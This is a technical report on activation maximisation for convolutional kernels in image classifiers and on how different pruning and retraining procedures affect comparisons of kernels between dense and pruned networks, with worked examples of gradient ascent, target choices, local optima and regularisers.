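# Activation maximisation of convolutional kernels in pruned and unpruned image classifiers

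## Kernels, channels and pruning in an image classifier

Activation maximisation is a technique for finding out what one part of an image classifier responds to. An image classifier takes a picture and returns a label such as "terrier". The technique leaves the trained classifier unchanged and alters the picture until the chosen part responds as strongly as possible. Researchers have applied it mostly to convolutional neural networks, whose basic part is the kernel, a small block of learned numbers that acts as a pattern detector. Pruning, which was developed separately, deletes many of those numbers to make a network smaller and reduce the computation it needs. Researchers can combine the two by making these pictures for a network with and without pruning and comparing them. Understanding the comparison requires knowing what a kernel is and how the various procedures called pruning differ.

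### From pixels to channels

A digital colour picture is three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. A kernel in the first layer of a convolutional network is a block of weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A block three pixels high, three wide and three colours deep, for example, has 27 weights. The network places this block over one corner of the picture, multiplies each weight by the number underneath, and adds the 27 products and a constant, the bias, to get one number. It then moves the block along by a pixel and repeats the calculation until the block has covered the whole picture. The resulting grid is the kernel's channel, which many papers call a feature map or activation map. Its values tend to be high where the patch of picture resembles the pattern in the weights.

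This sliding multiply-and-add is the convolution, and it uses the same weights at every position. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012), the paper on the network now called AlexNet, describes every neuron in such a layer as applying the same localised, linear filter. A kernel whose weights form a vertical edge therefore responds to vertical edges anywhere in the picture.

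A layer has many kernels and so puts out many channels. VGG-16, a much-studied network with 13 convolutional layers, has 64 kernels in its first layer, so its second layer receives 64 grids where the first received three. Each second-layer kernel needs a separate 3×3 grid of weights for every one of them. Write $A_i$ for input channel $i$, $w_{j,i}$ for the part of kernel $j$ that acts on it, and $b_j$ for the bias. Output channel $j$ is then

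$$A'_j = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(b_j + \sum_i w_{j,i} * A_i\Big)$$

where $*$ stands for convolution. ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, is the function $\max(0, x)$: it replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones alone. Without some such step, two convolutional layers in a row would amount to one larger convolution. ReLU also throws information away. A sum of −0.1 and a sum of −40 both come out as zero, so the channel does not distinguish a near miss from a patch that the weights strongly oppose.

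After the last convolutional layer, one or more fully connected layers, in which every output depends on every input, turn the channels into a score for each label. Researchers who label or score individual channels treat each one as a single detector and usually call it a unit.

The receptive field of a number in a channel is the part of the original picture that can affect it. With 3×3 kernels, it is 3 pixels wide after one layer and 5 after two. Pooling layers, which keep only the largest number in each 2×2 block, make it grow faster in later layers. In VGG-16, which takes pictures 224 pixels wide, the field is 40 pixels wide at the seventh convolutional layer and 196 at the thirteenth, so a late kernel can respond to most of a dog.

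A first-layer kernel has the same three colour grids as a picture, so its weights can be printed as a small colour image. Deeper kernels can't be shown this way. In *Looking at parameters*, Fleuret shows both cases for LeNet, an early network for handwritten digits. Its 32 first-layer kernels, printed as grey squares, look like edges in various orientations. Each second-layer kernel is a row of 32 such squares. Fleuret says these are harder to interpret because there are more of them and because they act on the first layer's activations instead of on pixels. A bright spot in the seventh square means only that the kernel responds to whatever first-layer kernel 7 detects at that position. According to *Visualizing Weights*, an article in the online journal Distill, people quite rarely look at weights beyond the first layer. Activation maximisation avoids the difficulty of interpreting deeper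 weights by working back to pixels from a kernel at any depth.

### Two meanings of "kernel"

Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022), in *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, point out that the literature sometimes uses "kernel" and "filter" interchangeably for two different objects. Like much pruning work, they use "filter" for all the weights that produce one output channel and "kernel" for the two-dimensional grid of weights that acts on one input channel. Other writers call the whole stack a kernel. This report follows that usage, so a *kernel* is all the weights that produce one output channel, and a *kernel slice* is the part of it that acts on one input channel ($w_{j,i}$ in the formula).

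VGG-16's second layer has 64 kernels and 4,096 kernel slices, so "half the kernels removed" could describe two very different networks, depending on whether "kernel" means a whole kernel or a slice. "Channel" is also ambiguous. *Structured Pruning for Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (He and Xiao, 2023) treats "channel pruning" as another name for removing whole kernels, because removing a kernel also removes its channel. But *Exploring the Regularity of Sparse Structure in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Mao, Han and colleagues, 2017) also uses "channel" for the weights in a layer that are applied to one input grid.

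### What pruning removes

Pruning deletes weights or, in practice, often fixes them at zero. Sparsity is the share of weights removed, though some papers use the word for the share that remains. The most common method, magnitude pruning, removes the weights closest to zero first. When applied to groups of weights, it starts with the groups whose absolute values have the smallest sum.

The effect of pruning half the weights in VGG-16's second layer depends on how they are grouped. The layer has 64 kernels, each with 64 slices of 3×3 weights, for a total of 36,864 weights. Removing half the weights individually leaves 64 kernels with an average of 288 weights each, scattered through their slices. Removing half the slices also leaves 64 kernels, but each uses only about 32 input channels. Removing half the kernels leaves 32 complete kernels and eliminates 32 output channels. The slices in the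 next layer that used those channels then have no input, and the method in *Pruning Filters for Efficient ConvNets* (Li, Kadav and colleagues, 2016) removes them too.

Removing single weights normally leaves the number of kernels unchanged, so each kernel in the dense network (the one with all its weights) can be compared with its counterpart in the pruned network. Removing whole kernels leaves some of the dense network's kernels without a counterpart. Li and colleagues note that single-weight pruning can also empty a kernel entirely, when all its weights fall below the threshold, and that it is hard to predict how many kernels this will affect.

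Removing whole kernels ("structured" pruning) speeds up a network on ordinary hardware, while removing single weights ("unstructured" pruning) needs special support to do so but usually allows more weights to be removed. Mao and colleagues measured the loss of accuracy by applying one pruning method at several group sizes on ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs. With 23.5% of VGG-16's convolutional weights left, the right label was among the network's top five guesses 90.56% of the time after single-weight pruning and 89.70% after slice pruning. Whole kernels were much harder to remove without losing accuracy, and AlexNet lost nearly a percentage point at the first pruning stage.

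The claim that most of a network is dispensable is much better supported for single weights than for whole kernels. Li and colleagues cut the weights of VGG-16 by 64% by removing kernels, with no rise in error, but they tested it on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, for which VGG-16 is very large. On ImageNet, removing 10.8% of the weights of ResNet-34, a 34-layer network with shortcut connections between layers, raised the error from 26.77% to 27.83%.

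Even when pruning removes single weights, the sparsity of the whole network overstates how much is removed from the kernels. Han, Tran and colleagues (2015), in *Learning both Weights and Connections for Efficient Neural Networks*, reduced AlexNet from 61 million weights to 6.7 million, a sparsity of 89%, without losing accuracy. Most of the deleted weights came from the fully connected layers, the two largest of which kept 9% of theirs. The first convolutional layer kept 84% and the other four kept between 35% and 38%. Adding up the five layers gives about 37%, so a comparison of kernels in that network shows the effect of removing about 63% of their weights, and only 16% in the first layer. Han and colleagues suspect that the first layer is so sensitive to pruning because it has just three input channels and therefore less redundancy.

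### What happens after pruning

Deleting weights usually lowers accuracy, so most pruning procedures retrain the network to recover it. These procedures differ in the starting values of the remaining weights and in the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the weights.

| Procedure | Surviving weights start from | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| No retraining | Their final trained values, and stay there | None |
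| Fine-tuning | Their final trained values | Small, usually constant |
| Learning-rate rewinding | Their final trained values | Original schedule, replayed from an earlier point |
| Weight rewinding | Their values at an earlier point in training | Original schedule from that point |
| Resetting to initialisation | Their original random values | Whole original schedule |
| Training from scratch | New random values | A full training schedule |

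The name "learning-rate rewinding" is a little misleading, since it rewinds no weights. "Rewinding" without a qualifier means weight rewinding below.

Pruning without retraining works up to a point. Han and colleagues could remove about half of AlexNet's connections this way without losing accuracy. Accuracy began to drop once only a third of the connections remained, whereas with retraining it began to drop only when a tenth remained. Hamblin and colleagues skip retraining because they want to isolate a part of the network exactly as training left it.

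Fine-tuning was the standard retraining method until Renda, Frankle and Carbin (2020), in *Comparing Rewinding and Fine-tuning in Neural Network Pruning*, found that both kinds of rewinding gave higher accuracy at the same sparsity, on image classifiers and on a translation network. By repeatedly pruning individual weights and retraining with learning-rate rewinding, they kept the full accuracy of ResNet-50, a 50-layer relative of ResNet-34, with about a sixth of its weights.

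Whether a pruned network benefits from keeping its old weights seems to depend on what the pruning removed. In *Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2018) trained networks with pruned shapes from scratch. Where pruning had removed whole kernels, this mostly did as well as fine-tuning or better. One pruned ResNet-34 reached 73.03% on ImageNet from new random weights and 72.56% from inherited ones. Where pruning had removed single weights, inheritance helped on ImageNet. ResNet-50 with 60% of its convolutional weights removed reached 76.09% after fine-tuning and 74.91% from scratch, even with extra training. For a comparison of kernels, the origin of the weights matters more than the point or so of accuracy. A network trained from new random weights shares only its shape with its dense original, so there is no particular reason for its twelfth kernel to resemble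 the original's twelfth kernel.

### Iterative magnitude pruning and lottery tickets

Much of the work on what pruned networks inherit uses one procedure, iterative magnitude pruning. Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, ran it as follows:

1. Give a network random starting weights and save a copy of them.
2. Train the network.
3. Delete a fixed share, typically 20%, of the weights that remain, taking those with the smallest magnitudes.
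4. Set every surviving weight back to its value in the saved copy.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the network is sparse enough, then train it a last time.

Each round removes 20% of the remaining weights, so $0.8^n$ of the original weights remain after $n$ rounds. That is 80% after one round, 51.2% after three and about 10.7% after ten. The amount removed shrinks from 20% of the original weights in the first round to less than 3% in the tenth. Ten rounds take ten training runs, plus one more for the final network.

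In the deeper networks, Frankle and Carbin ranked weights across all convolutional layers together, because pruning every layer at the same rate turns the small ones into bottlenecks. In VGG-19, a deeper version of VGG-16, the first layer has 1,728 weights and the last has 2.35 million. Ranking weights together can prune layers at different rates, so a sparsity figure for the whole network is a poor guide to the sparsity of any one layer.

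This procedure was meant to test the lottery ticket hypothesis, which is that a dense network with random starting weights contains a much smaller subnetwork that, trained alone from those same starting weights, matches the dense network's accuracy in no more training steps. Such a subnetwork is called a "winning ticket". In a small fully connected network for handwritten digits, Frankle and Carbin found tickets that matched the original with 3.6% of the weights. When they kept the same connections but drew new random starting values, accuracy began to fall when 21.1% of the weights remained. Small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 stayed above their original accuracy until about 2% of the weights were left.

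Resetting to the initial weights worked less well in larger networks. Liu and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10 the original starting values beat new random ones only at a low learning rate, which gave worse accuracy overall. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) confirmed the problem on ImageNet, where a pruned ResNet-50 reset to its initial weights scored 2.4 points below the dense network and barely above a randomly pruned one. They solved this by changing step 4 to rewind the weights to a copy saved early in training. For ResNet-50, a copy saved after about 5 of 90 passes through the data was enough to recover full accuracy. They call such a subnetwork "matching" rather than a winning ticket, since its weights are no longer random.

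Whether a pruned network can recover its full accuracy may depend on how sensitive its training is to the order of the pictures. To test this, researchers train two copies of a network from the same point with the pictures in different orders, then blend the two sets of final weights in varying proportions. If no blend has a much higher error than the two copies, both have settled into the same region of solutions, so the order did not affect which region they reached. Very sparse subnetworks reached full accuracy only when they passed this test, and the pruned ResNet-50 began to pass it at about the rewinding point where it recovered its accuracy.

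Later work suggests that a ticket carries over a lot from the dense network. Maene, Li and Moens (2021), in *Towards Understanding Iterative Magnitude Pruning*, argue that tickets retrain to the regions the dense network had already found, and that finding a ticket requires training the dense network first. Oh, Baik and Lee (2025), in *Find A Winning Sign*, kept only the positions and signs of the surviving weights and drew new magnitudes. With a modified pruning procedure, the new network trained to nearly the dense network's accuracy, and its solution passed the same kind of blending test against the original sparse solution. This result is at least plausible for kernels, since reversing a kernel's signs turns a detector of light-to-dark edges into a detector of dark-to-light edges.

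These results give some reason to expect the kernels of a pruned network to resemble those of its dense original, at least when the surviving weights are inherited. But accuracy and blending tests measure the errors of whole networks, and two networks with different detectors can make equally few errors. It therefore remains unclear whether the surviving kernels still detect the same things when most of the weights are removed without loss of accuracy.

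## How an image is optimised to activate a kernel

Training holds the pictures fixed and adjusts the weights. Activation maximisation holds the weights fixed and adjusts the picture. Write $x$ for a picture, treated as a list of pixel values, and $a(x)$ for the response of the chosen unit to it. The aim is to find

$$x^* = \arg\max_x a(x),$$

the picture with the highest response. Nobody can try every picture, so the search starts from one picture and improves it. The gradient $\partial a/\partial x$ has one number per pixel value, which gives the rate at which the response would rise if that value rose slightly. Adding a small multiple of the gradient to the picture therefore raises the response:

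$$x \leftarrow x + \eta\,\frac{\partial a}{\partial x}$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size. Repeating the update is called gradient ascent, and the final image is called the maximising image, although it is usually not the true maximiser $x^*$.

### Where the method comes from

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) introduced the method in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*. Until then, researchers had mostly looked at printed first-layer weights. Erhan and colleagues wanted a similar view of the second and third layers of two kinds of network, both trained without labels on handwritten digits and on small patches of natural photographs. They kept the image's norm $\|x\|$, the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values, at a fixed value $\rho$ by rescaling the image after each step to the average norm of the training examples.

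Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied the method to a convolutional classifier trained on ImageNet. Their target was the score $S_c(x)$ that the last layer gives to a class $c$, such as "ostrich". They subtracted a penalty for the norm instead of fixing it, maximising $S_c(x) - \lambda\|x\|^2$, where $\lambda$ sets the penalty's strength. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, then made such images for units at every layer of a network close to AlexNet, including its convolutional kernels. The update rule has hardly changed since. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, state it in the same form for three convolutional networks and a vision transformer, a newer type of image classifier.

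### The algorithm

1. Choose a layer, a kernel in that layer, and a way of turning the kernel's channel into one number, such as its mean. This number is the target.
2. Make a starting picture, usually plain grey with faint random noise.
3. Run the network forward on the picture and record the target.
4. Work backwards from the target to the pixels to get the gradient.
5. Divide the gradient by its norm.
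6. Add $\eta$ times the result to the picture, and apply any limit on the pixels.
7. Repeat steps 3 to 6 for a fixed number of steps, or until the target stops rising or passes a chosen threshold.

Step 4 uses backpropagation, as training does, but continues it one stage further, to the image. Backpropagation goes through the layers in reverse. At a convolution, it convolves the gradient with a flipped copy of each kernel slice. At a ReLU, it passes the gradient on only where the ReLU's input was positive. At a max-pooling layer, it passes the gradient only to the largest number in each block.

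Step 5 is optional but common. Gradients can be very small or very large, so a step size that suits one kernel may barely change the picture for another. With a normalised gradient, every step moves the picture the same distance. This makes the ascent smooth, according to Chollet's *How convolutional neural networks see the world* (2016).

*Visualizing what convnets learn* (Chollet, 2020), a later example for the software library Keras, maximises the mean of one channel in a middle layer of ResNet50V2, a variant of ResNet-50. The mean leaves out a border two positions wide. The image is 180 pixels square and starts as noise between −0.125 and 0.125, while the network's input range is −1 to 1. The code takes 30 steps with $\eta = 10$.

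Each step has a length of 10, spread across 180 × 180 × 3 = 97,200 values, so it changes a typical value by about $10/\sqrt{97{,}200} \approx 0.03$. Thirty steps can therefore change a typical value by at most about 0.96. The example sets no explicit limit on the image, but the fixed number and length of the steps limit how far it can change.

Before displaying the result, the code crops 25 pixels from each side, centres the values and rescales them to a standard contrast. A faint pattern and a strong one can therefore look equally vivid, so readers need the recorded target value to tell them apart.

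The example's layer is also slightly awkward for studying kernels because it is the end of a residual block. There, the network adds a kernel's output to a channel carried over from earlier layers by a shortcut, so the picture reflects the sum. *Interpreting what ConvNets learn*, a chapter of the textbook *Deep Learning with Python*, uses nearly the same method but takes its target directly from a convolutional layer of another network, Xception. One of its pictures is a pattern of horizontal lines, which the chapter compares to water or fur.

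Other researchers run the ascent for much longer. Zhu and Cangelosi use 1,000 steps. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, use 2,560 and report that plain gradient ascent keeps improving as the number of steps grows exponentially. The stopping point therefore often depends on how long researchers are willing to wait, and two images may differ only because they were made with different numbers of steps.

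### A first-layer kernel worked by hand

For a first-layer kernel the answer can be found without a computer. Take a kernel that acts on a grey picture and has no bias:

$$w = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & -1\\ 2 & 0 & -2\\ 1 & 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The Sobel kernel $w$ is a standard edge detector that responds where the left side of a patch is lighter than the right. Its response to a patch $x$ is the sum of products $w \cdot x$. The gradient of that sum with respect to $x$ is $w$ for every patch, so each step of gradient ascent adds a multiple of $w$ to the patch.

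The squared weights add up to 12, so the patch $x = c\,w$ gives a response of $12c$. Without a limit on the patch, $c$ can be arbitrarily large, so no patch gives the largest response. Deeper kernels have much the same problem, because a ReLU has no upper limit. The search therefore needs a bound on the image, and the choice of bound changes the result.

Suppose first that the norm of the patch may not exceed 1. The best patch then points in the same direction as the weights:

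$$\frac{w}{\|w\|} \approx \begin{pmatrix} 0.29 & 0 & -0.29\\ 0.58 & 0 & -0.58\\ 0.29 & 0 & -0.29 \end{pmatrix}$$

The kernel's response is $\|w\| = \sqrt{12} \approx 3.46$. Erhan and colleagues describe this case when they say that the best input for a first-layer unit is proportional to its filter.

Now suppose instead that each pixel may take any value from −1 to 1. Each pixel can be set separately, so every pixel with a positive weight should be 1 and every pixel with a negative weight −1:

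$$\mathrm{sign}(w) = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & ? & -1\\ 1 & ? & -1\\ 1 & ? & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The response is 8, the sum of the weights' absolute values. The middle column has question marks because the kernel's weights there are zero, so those pixels can take any value without changing the response.

Both solutions are standard results for linear functions. *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (2019) gives them as two cases of one formula. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) uses the sign rule to find the small change to an image that most disturbs a classifier.

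The kernel weights the middle row twice as heavily as the other rows, which is visible in the first patch but not in the second. The responses of 3.46 and 8 can't be compared directly, because the second patch is allowed to be much stronger. Each patch gives the highest response only under its own bound. Scaling the first patch up until its largest pixels reach 1 gives a response of 6, compared with 8 for the second patch. Setting the middle column of the second patch to zero and scaling the patch down to a norm of 1 gives 3.27, compared with 3.46 for the first.

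Under gradient ascent, the constraint also affects the undetermined pixels. If the code rescales the patch to a fixed norm after each step, the noise in the middle column gradually fades out. If the code only clips pixels to the allowed range, the middle column keeps its starting noise, which a viewer might mistake for texture the kernel detects. Pruning single weights adds zeros to the kernel, which leaves more pixels undetermined. With clipping, the middle-row pixels reach their limits in about half as many steps as the corner pixels, so a run that stops early gives a patch like $w$ and a longer one gives $\mathrm{sign}(w)$.

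The same argument applies to real first-layer kernels, which have three colour slices instead of one. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes that optimised inputs for first-layer units roughly show the filters themselves. Comparing a first-layer kernel's weights with its maximising image is therefore a useful check on an implementation.

### Choosing the target

A kernel produces a channel of numbers, but the optimisation needs a single number to maximise. The textbook chapter *Learned Features* gives two usual choices, the value at one position in the channel or the sum over all positions. Maximising the sum is equivalent to maximising the mean. Olah and colleagues optimised for whole channels in most of their images.

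Maximising the kernel's activation at a single position changes only the pixels in that position's receptive field, because the other pixels have no gradient. If the objective is the channel's mean activation instead, the whole image changes and tends to fill with repetitions of the pattern that activates the kernel.

The two targets can also give different patterns. For the Sobel kernel, with pixels between −1 and 1, maximising the response at one position gives a single edge from light to dark. Maximising the channel mean before the ReLU gives almost no pattern. As the kernel slides across the picture, it multiplies each pixel away from the border once by each of its nine weights, which add up to zero, so changing the pixel doesn't change the mean. After the ReLU, negative responses no longer cancel positive ones, and the best picture is a set of vertical stripes, with two light columns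 followed by two dark ones. The response is 8 at half the positions and zero at the other half, so the mean is 4 if the edges of the picture are ignored. A viewer who saw only the stripes might conclude that the kernel detects stripes, although a single edge is enough to produce its full response.

Whether the target is the value before or after the ReLU matters most at the start of a run. If the Sobel kernel's sum at the chosen position is −0.3, the ReLU outputs zero, and it still does if the patch changes slightly. The gradient after the ReLU is therefore zero for every pixel, and the image never changes. With one position as the target, about half of all random starts fail in this way, as does an even grey patch. The value before the ReLU has gradient $w$ for the same patches, so the ascent proceeds normally. Erhan and colleagues likewise maximised the sum that goes into the unit's activation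 function, which in their networks was an S-shaped curve instead of a ReLU.

The search can also minimise a kernel's response if it uses the value before the ReLU. *Learned Features* shows a unit in Inception V1, an ImageNet classifier also called GoogLeNet, that responds most strongly to wheels and most negatively to something that seems to have eyes. The ReLU sets all negative values to zero, so the search could not find the second image using the value after it. The differences between negative values are also lost to the rest of the network, so it is unclear how much the eyes matter.

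Moving the target to before its own ReLU does not stop silent ReLUs in earlier layers from blocking the gradient. One remedy is to change the backward pass temporarily. *Source code for visual.redirect_relu*, from a visualisation library for PyTorch, replaces the usual rule for the first 16 steps. If a ReLU layer would pass back no gradient at all for a picture, the code lets gradient through the silent ReLUs wherever it would push their inputs up. Without such a remedy, a blank result may mean only that the starting picture left the kernel silent, and in a pruned network it is easy to mistake this for a dead kernel.

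Optimising an image for a class involves a similar choice between maximising the class's raw score and maximising its probability, which a final step, the softmax, calculates from the scores of all classes. Simonyan and colleagues chose the raw score because lowering the scores of other classes also raises the class's probability. Olah and colleagues also got better pictures from raw scores, but suggest the reason may simply be that the softmax makes optimisation harder.

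Maximising a raw score or channel mean has the opposite weakness, since it does not limit how strongly other units respond. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) gives the example of an image optimised for "hartebeest", which is likely to also strongly activate the unit for "impala", a similar antelope. The image may therefore not show what is distinctive about a hartebeest.

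### Why deeper kernels have many local optima

A local optimum is a picture that no small change can improve, even though a very different picture might score higher. Before the ReLU, a first-layer kernel at one position has none apart from the best patch itself, because the gradient is the same everywhere. A second-layer kernel already can. Suppose one adds the output of the Sobel kernel to a fifth of the output of the reversed Sobel kernel, which detects edges from dark to light:

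$$a(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w \cdot x) + 0.2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-w \cdot x)$$

If the starting noise is slightly lighter on the left, the first term is active and gradient ascent climbs to the light-to-dark edge, with a response of 8. If the noise is slightly lighter on the right, only the second term has a gradient, so the ascent climbs to the opposite edge and stops at a response of 1.6. To get from there to the light-to-dark edge, it would have to pass through an even patch with a response of zero, but gradient ascent follows the direction that increases the response.

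*Leaky ReLUs That Differ in Forward and Backward Pass Facilitate Activation Maximization* (Linse, Barth and Martinetz, 2024) gives a similar example with independent pixels. The global optimum is an entirely white image, but each pixel ends up white or black depending on which side of zero it started. With 100 pixels, there are $2^{100}$ local optima, only one of which is the global optimum.

In a deep network, every kernel in the earlier layers has such on-off switches at every position. The response is a linear function of the picture, and the gradient points in a fixed direction, until a switch flips and changes that direction. Max pooling adds to the effect because it passes the gradient only to the position with the largest value in each block, so the ascent strengthens whichever pattern happened to be strongest. Even the first-layer stripes have this problem on a small scale. Shifting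 them sideways by a pixel gives an equally good picture, and noise can start different shifts in different parts of the picture, leaving seams where they meet.

Linse and colleagues also tested whether ordinary runs fall short of the maximum in a real network, ResNet-18. They left the forward pass unchanged but let a small share of the gradient through inactive ReLUs in the backward pass. After 500 steps, the average response of the target class was about 330, compared with about 300 for the ordinary method. When the picture was slightly blurred and rotated after each step, the averages were about 130 and 100 respectively. The ordinary pictures were therefore well short of the maximum. Some of the gap may reflect slow progress instead of local optima, since both methods may still have been improving after 500 steps.

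Although a higher response is good evidence of a better search, altering the gradient can also change the subject of the picture. When the share was much too high, the image for the class "poncho" showed something like animal faces. The researchers speculate that a part of the network that processes faces had come to dominate.

### What a different start changes

Published findings seem to conflict on how much the starting image affects the result. Erhan and colleagues ran the optimisation from nine random starts per unit and were surprised that most runs led to roughly the same pattern, with similar maximum responses. Linse and colleagues report that the result depends strongly on the starting image. Network and image size probably explain part of the difference. The early networks had only a few layers and took patches of 12 × 12 pixels or digit images of 28 × 28, whereas a current classifier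 has far more layers and takes images with tens of thousands of values. When Erhan and colleagues tried patches of 20 × 20 pixels, the runs no longer converged on a single optimum.

The kind of starting image also matters. Two samples of random noise differ in every pixel but are statistically alike, and a 2019 survey by Nguyen and colleagues reports that runs from different noise often converge to similar pictures. Xiao and Kreiman (2019) measured this for units in several ImageNet classifiers in *Gradient-free activation maximization for identifying effective stimuli*. Across ten random starts, the standard deviation of the final response was less than 10% of its value, and the pictures differed pixel by pixel but kept their main colours and shapes. Their method uses an evolutionary search instead of gradient ascent, and it searches only pictures that a trained image generator can produce.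 This restriction probably makes the results more alike than a free search over pixels would.

Xiao and Kreiman also compared searches that started from the photographs that activated each unit most and least. The choice made no difference to the final response in an early layer, but in later layers the most activating photographs led to somewhat higher responses. This suggests that the search gets closer to the true maximum in early layers than in late ones.

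Starting the optimisation from an image other than noise can change what the final picture shows. In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016) sorted the training pictures for one class into ten groups of similar pictures and averaged 15 from each group to make ten starting images. For "bell pepper", the results included a single red pepper, several yellow ones and green ones on the plant. For "grocery store", they included rows of produce and a shop front. The method also produced distinct pictures for units inside the network, especially in later layers. The pictures made for a unit all activate it, but a run from noise usually finds only one of them or a mixture.

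Another way to find such alternatives is to optimise several pictures together and reward differences between them, as *Diverse feature visualizations* (Cadena, Weis and colleagues, 2018) does for hidden units. In an example from Olah and colleagues, a single optimised picture for one GoogLeNet unit showed eyes and downward curves, as if the unit detected the tops of dogs' heads. Four pictures optimised to differ included some without eyes and one with upward curves, but all four showed fur. Olah and colleagues caution that rewarding differences can itself add unrelated details, including eyes. A random restart is a weaker test than either method, because nothing makes it produce a different kind of picture.

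Repeating a run exactly does not always reproduce the same image. *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025) reports that six runs from the same noise, with the same settings and fixed random seeds, gave similar but visibly different images. A probable cause is rounding on graphics processors, which can vary slightly between runs and send the ascent along different paths. If the images for a kernel and its pruned counterpart differ no more than the images from two runs on the same kernel, the difference is not evidence that pruning changed anything.

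Several runs per kernel also raise the question of which picture to show. Erhan and colleagues kept the one with the highest response. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) recommends choosing by eye instead, after finding that the clearest face was not the picture with the highest response. That study targeted a face-selective region in a model of human brain activity, so the researchers already knew to look for a face. For a kernel whose preferred pattern is unknown, choosing by eye favours pictures that look like something familiar. Showing the pictures from all the runs, with their responses, avoids having to choose.

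## How regularisation shapes the image

Bounding the pixel values is enough to give a readable picture for a first-layer kernel, but usually not for a deeper one. For deeper kernels, the search tends to fill the image with fine, high-frequency patterns, in which the brightness rises and falls many times across the picture. These patterns look like nothing in particular, although the unit responds to them very strongly. Most methods therefore add a regulariser, which is a penalty, constraint or random change that steers the search towards smoother or more natural pictures. Each regulariser introduces its own visual features, which a viewer unfamiliar with them may attribute to the kernel.

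### Why the search ends in noise

Researchers only partly understand where the noise comes from. *Feature Visualization*, by Olah and colleagues, attributes much of it to pooling and to strided convolutions, whose kernels move more than one pixel at a time. A kernel three pixels wide that moves in steps of two covers every second column twice and the columns in between once, and the same goes for rows. In the backward pass, each pixel collects gradient from every kernel position that covered it, so if all the weights were equal, some pixels would get four times as much gradient as others. Max pooling also makes the gradient uneven, since it passes gradient to only one number in each block. Each step of the ascent adds some of this grid pattern to the image. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026), which applies the technique to image generators, notes that every convolutional block contributes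 such a pattern and that deeper layers have more blocks between them and the image.

Yosinski and colleagues tentatively suggest another cause. They found that first-layer kernels for the coarsest edges had an average response of 90 to photographs, compared with 5.4 for the finest edges. A second-layer kernel that uses both probably needs larger weights on the fine-edge channels to make up the difference. Backpropagation multiplies the gradient by the same weights, so each update to the image would change fine detail more than coarse shapes.

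The noise is closely related to adversarial examples, which are photographs altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to make a classifier give a wrong label. Both are made by following the gradient with respect to the pixels, and both work because many tiny changes add up. If the response is roughly linear, shifting each of the 97,200 values in a 180-pixel-square colour picture by 0.01 in the direction that raises the response has as much effect as shifting 972 typical values by a full unit. An attacker stops while the photograph still looks the same, but activation maximisation starts from faint noise and keeps going, so the pattern makes up the whole picture.

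*Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) adds that these patterns appear less often in networks trained to resist adversarial examples. This supports the connection and suggests that the noise reflects something about the network, not only a fault in the search.

### Penalties on the pixels

A penalty $R(x)$ changes the goal of the search to

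$$x^* = \arg\max_x \big(a(x) - \lambda R(x)\big),$$

where $\lambda$ again sets the penalty's strength. Yosinski and colleagues use a more flexible version. After each gradient step, they apply an operation $r$ that makes the picture slightly more regular:

$$x \leftarrow r\Big(x + \eta\,\frac{\partial a}{\partial x}\Big)$$

The simplest regulariser is L2 decay, which multiplies every pixel value by a number slightly below 1, such as 0.9999. It corresponds to the squared-norm penalty that Simonyan and colleagues used. The penalty grows with the square of each pixel value, so L2 decay stops a few extreme pixels from dominating the picture. If the decay is too strong, no picture forms.

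*Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them* (Mahendran and Vedaldi, 2014) penalises the sixth power of the pixel values instead of the square. This penalty hardly affects moderate values but rises steeply for large ones, so it works like a soft limit on the pixel range.

Two operations from Yosinski and colleagues set unimportant pixels to zero. One zeroes the pixels with the smallest values. The other zeroes those that contribute least to the response, with contribution estimated by multiplying each pixel by its gradient. One of their recommended settings blanks 90% of the pixels in this way and leaves a sparse outline of the important regions. The empty background therefore comes from the setting and doesn't mean that the unit responds more strongly to empty backgrounds.

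Norm penalties have no effect on noise as such, because they depend on which values a picture contains and not on where they are. Total variation measures the differences between neighbouring pixels instead. For a grey picture with value $x_{i,j}$ in row $i$ and column $j$, it is

$$R_{TV}(x) = \sum_{i,j}\Big((x_{i,j+1}-x_{i,j})^2 + (x_{i+1,j}-x_{i,j})^2\Big)^{\beta/2}$$

with differences across the border counted as zero. The classic version has $\beta = 1$. Consider two pictures of 4 × 4 pixels, one smooth apart from a single edge and one noisy:

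$$\text{smooth}=\begin{pmatrix}0&0&1&1\\0&0&1&1\\0&0&1&1\\0&0&1&1\end{pmatrix}\qquad \text{noisy}=\begin{pmatrix}0&1&0&1\\1&0&1&0\\0&1&0&1\\1&0&1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

A smooth 4×4 image with two columns of zeros beside two columns of ones has the same number of zeros and ones as a 4×4 checkerboard, eight of each, so L2 decay penalises them equally. Their total variation differs. The smooth image has one jump of size 1 in each row, which gives a total variation of 4. In the checkerboard, nine pixels differ from both their right-hand and lower neighbours and contribute $\sqrt{2}$ each. Six pixels along the right and bottom borders have only one such neighbour and contribute 1 each. The total is $9\sqrt{2} + 6 \approx 18.7$.

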